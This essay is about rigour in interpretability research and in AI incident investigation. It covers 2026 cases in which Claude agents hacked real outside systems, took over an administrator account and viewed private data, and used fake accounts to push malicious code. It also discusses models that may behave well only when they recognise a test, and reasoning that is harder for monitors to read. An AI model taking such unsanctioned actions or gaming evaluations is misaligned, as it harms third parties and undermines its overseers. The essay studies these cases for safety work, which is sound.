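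Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind works in a similar way. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they follow their curiosity for about two weeks, then look for an objective task that can show whether what they found is true and useful. If it isn't, they change direction. This is looser than a fixed protocol because they choose the task after exploring, but the task can still show that they were wrong.

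Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each stage, and a protocol fixed in advance may turn out to be a bad one. For example, Anthropic's researchers changed the grading rules for the auditing game with natural language autoencoders, perhaps for the better. But if they had written the new rules before any trial, nobody would need to ask whether the change favoured their tool.

Incident investigators often have no second set of data, since they may be studying a single event. They can generate new evidence by resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript. They can decide how to grade the continuations before producing them. The results will then show what the model tends to do in that situation, though not in others.

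### How investigators worded their findings in 2026

Anthropic's explanation of its hacking incidents changed within six weeks. Forkast reports that in July the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter to Congress, in which Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later backed away from this explanation.

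By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The July explanation had correctly identified a cause of the models' access to real systems, but it did not explain why the models attacked those systems.

The September assessment had better evidence. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the assessment drew on resampled transcripts, tests outside the original context and analysis of activations. The January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, shows how Anthropic expressed its confidence. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model accidentally broke its intended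 target, then tried and failed eight times to quit the task. It then found an outside organisation's machine, took over an administrator account and viewed one person's private information.

Anthropic found that the model "appeared to believe" that this machine was part of the exercise. The model mentioned the possibility of an unrelated third party in only 1% of its written reasoning blocks, and those blocks clustered around one point in the run. When researchers questioned the model later, it described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time. The other 21% of the time, it said the machine was real but still part of the exercise.

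"Appeared" is the right word because answers to later questions do not record what the model represented during the attack, and written reasoning can leave things out. The 1% also matters because it means the possibility of harming an outsider did come up. Anthropic called the model's disregard for that possibility concerning, though it was less concerned about this incident than about the other three. SC Media kept "appeared to believe" when reporting the finding, but one paragraph earlier it wrote that the model attacked the machine "believing" it was part of the challenge. Stan wrote that in all four cases the environment lied to the model "and the model believed it".

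Anthropic also arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to check its account. Their first agreement runs for eight weeks and lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information.

Two investigations have been published of a separate case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate applies to this test, in which the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in general releases.

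XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a run in which the model wanted a real developer to accept malicious code and applied pressure through fake accounts. In both investigations, no other model behaved as aggressively as Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI disagree, however, about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test.

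These explanations lead to different predictions. If training is responsible, the newer models should still behave well when they do not recognise a test. Nanda describes an intervention in which researchers at Anthropic calculated the difference between a model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it during evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then seemed much less likely to treat the situation as a test. The same method might distinguish between the two explanations for the newer models, provided that the subtraction does not change their behaviour in some other way.

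Developers can also correct a claim after publishing it. Anthropic published its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Three days later, it added a note that its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers of the first version could have thought that the testers had attacked the whole system. The note also limited some statements about risk to failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview.

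### How much rigour is enough?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now works directly on safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the problems it cares about.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for this approach. Nanda says the team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve scores for how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. When the team tried them on concrete tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. But simpler methods, such as linear probes, did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A true finding may also be useless, and a rule about wording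 cannot fix that.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task does not show when the same method will work elsewhere. Both positions seem right, but for different claims. If a company says a monitor catches 90% of a certain kind of attack, a fair test on such attacks is enough, however the monitor works internally. If it says the monitor will catch attacks nobody has yet seen, it needs a reason to expect the result to carry over. Nanda still wants rigour in such cases. He points out that if a model planted a security flaw in important code, people would need a rigorous account of whether it had done so on purpose or by mistake.

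*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from trying to fully decompose models to research that could help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey argues that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If reading what models write does become less reliable, waiting for a complete theory would leave investigators without tools when they need them. Lindsey also wants public explanations of why models misbehave, and readers of those explanations will seldom be able to check the internal evidence themselves.

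In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that detailed reverse-engineering will succeed. They argue that large models are probably too complex to reduce to a mechanism people can follow, and that years of work have produced little practical benefit. They would start instead from larger patterns in a model's representations. If they are right, stricter reporting of circuits would make the claims more accurate, but the research still wouldn't be worthwhile. Considerable effort would be wasted, since Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering.

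Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends exploratory work in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Researchers cannot test a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, and they often find one by exploring without a plan. If they published only confirmed results, other people could not follow up on the unconfirmed ones. Clearly labeling results as preliminary removes much of the risk that readers will take them for proof. In its *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper".

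### One finding, written twice

The 2026 search for hallucination neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B could have led to a report like this:

> Researchers have found the nine neurons that make Gemma hallucinate. Switching them off changes the model's accuracy (p < 0.001), and they also predict false answers to medical questions.

Each number behind this summary is real, but the summary leaves out the control with random neurons. Switching the neurons off also made Gemma slightly less accurate, which is not what one would expect if they caused its false answers. A report that stays within the evidence is longer:

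> A probe trained on trivia questions selected nine of 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activations help predict whether the model will answer correctly. A probe trained on trivia also predicted errors on biomedical questions (AUROC 0.868, where guessing gives 0.5). Suppressing the nine neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. When we repeated the search on resampled data, it often selected different neurons, so others may predict errors equally well. We have not yet tested whether suppressing neurons closely correlated with these nine has the same effect, and we do not claim that the nine cause hallucination.
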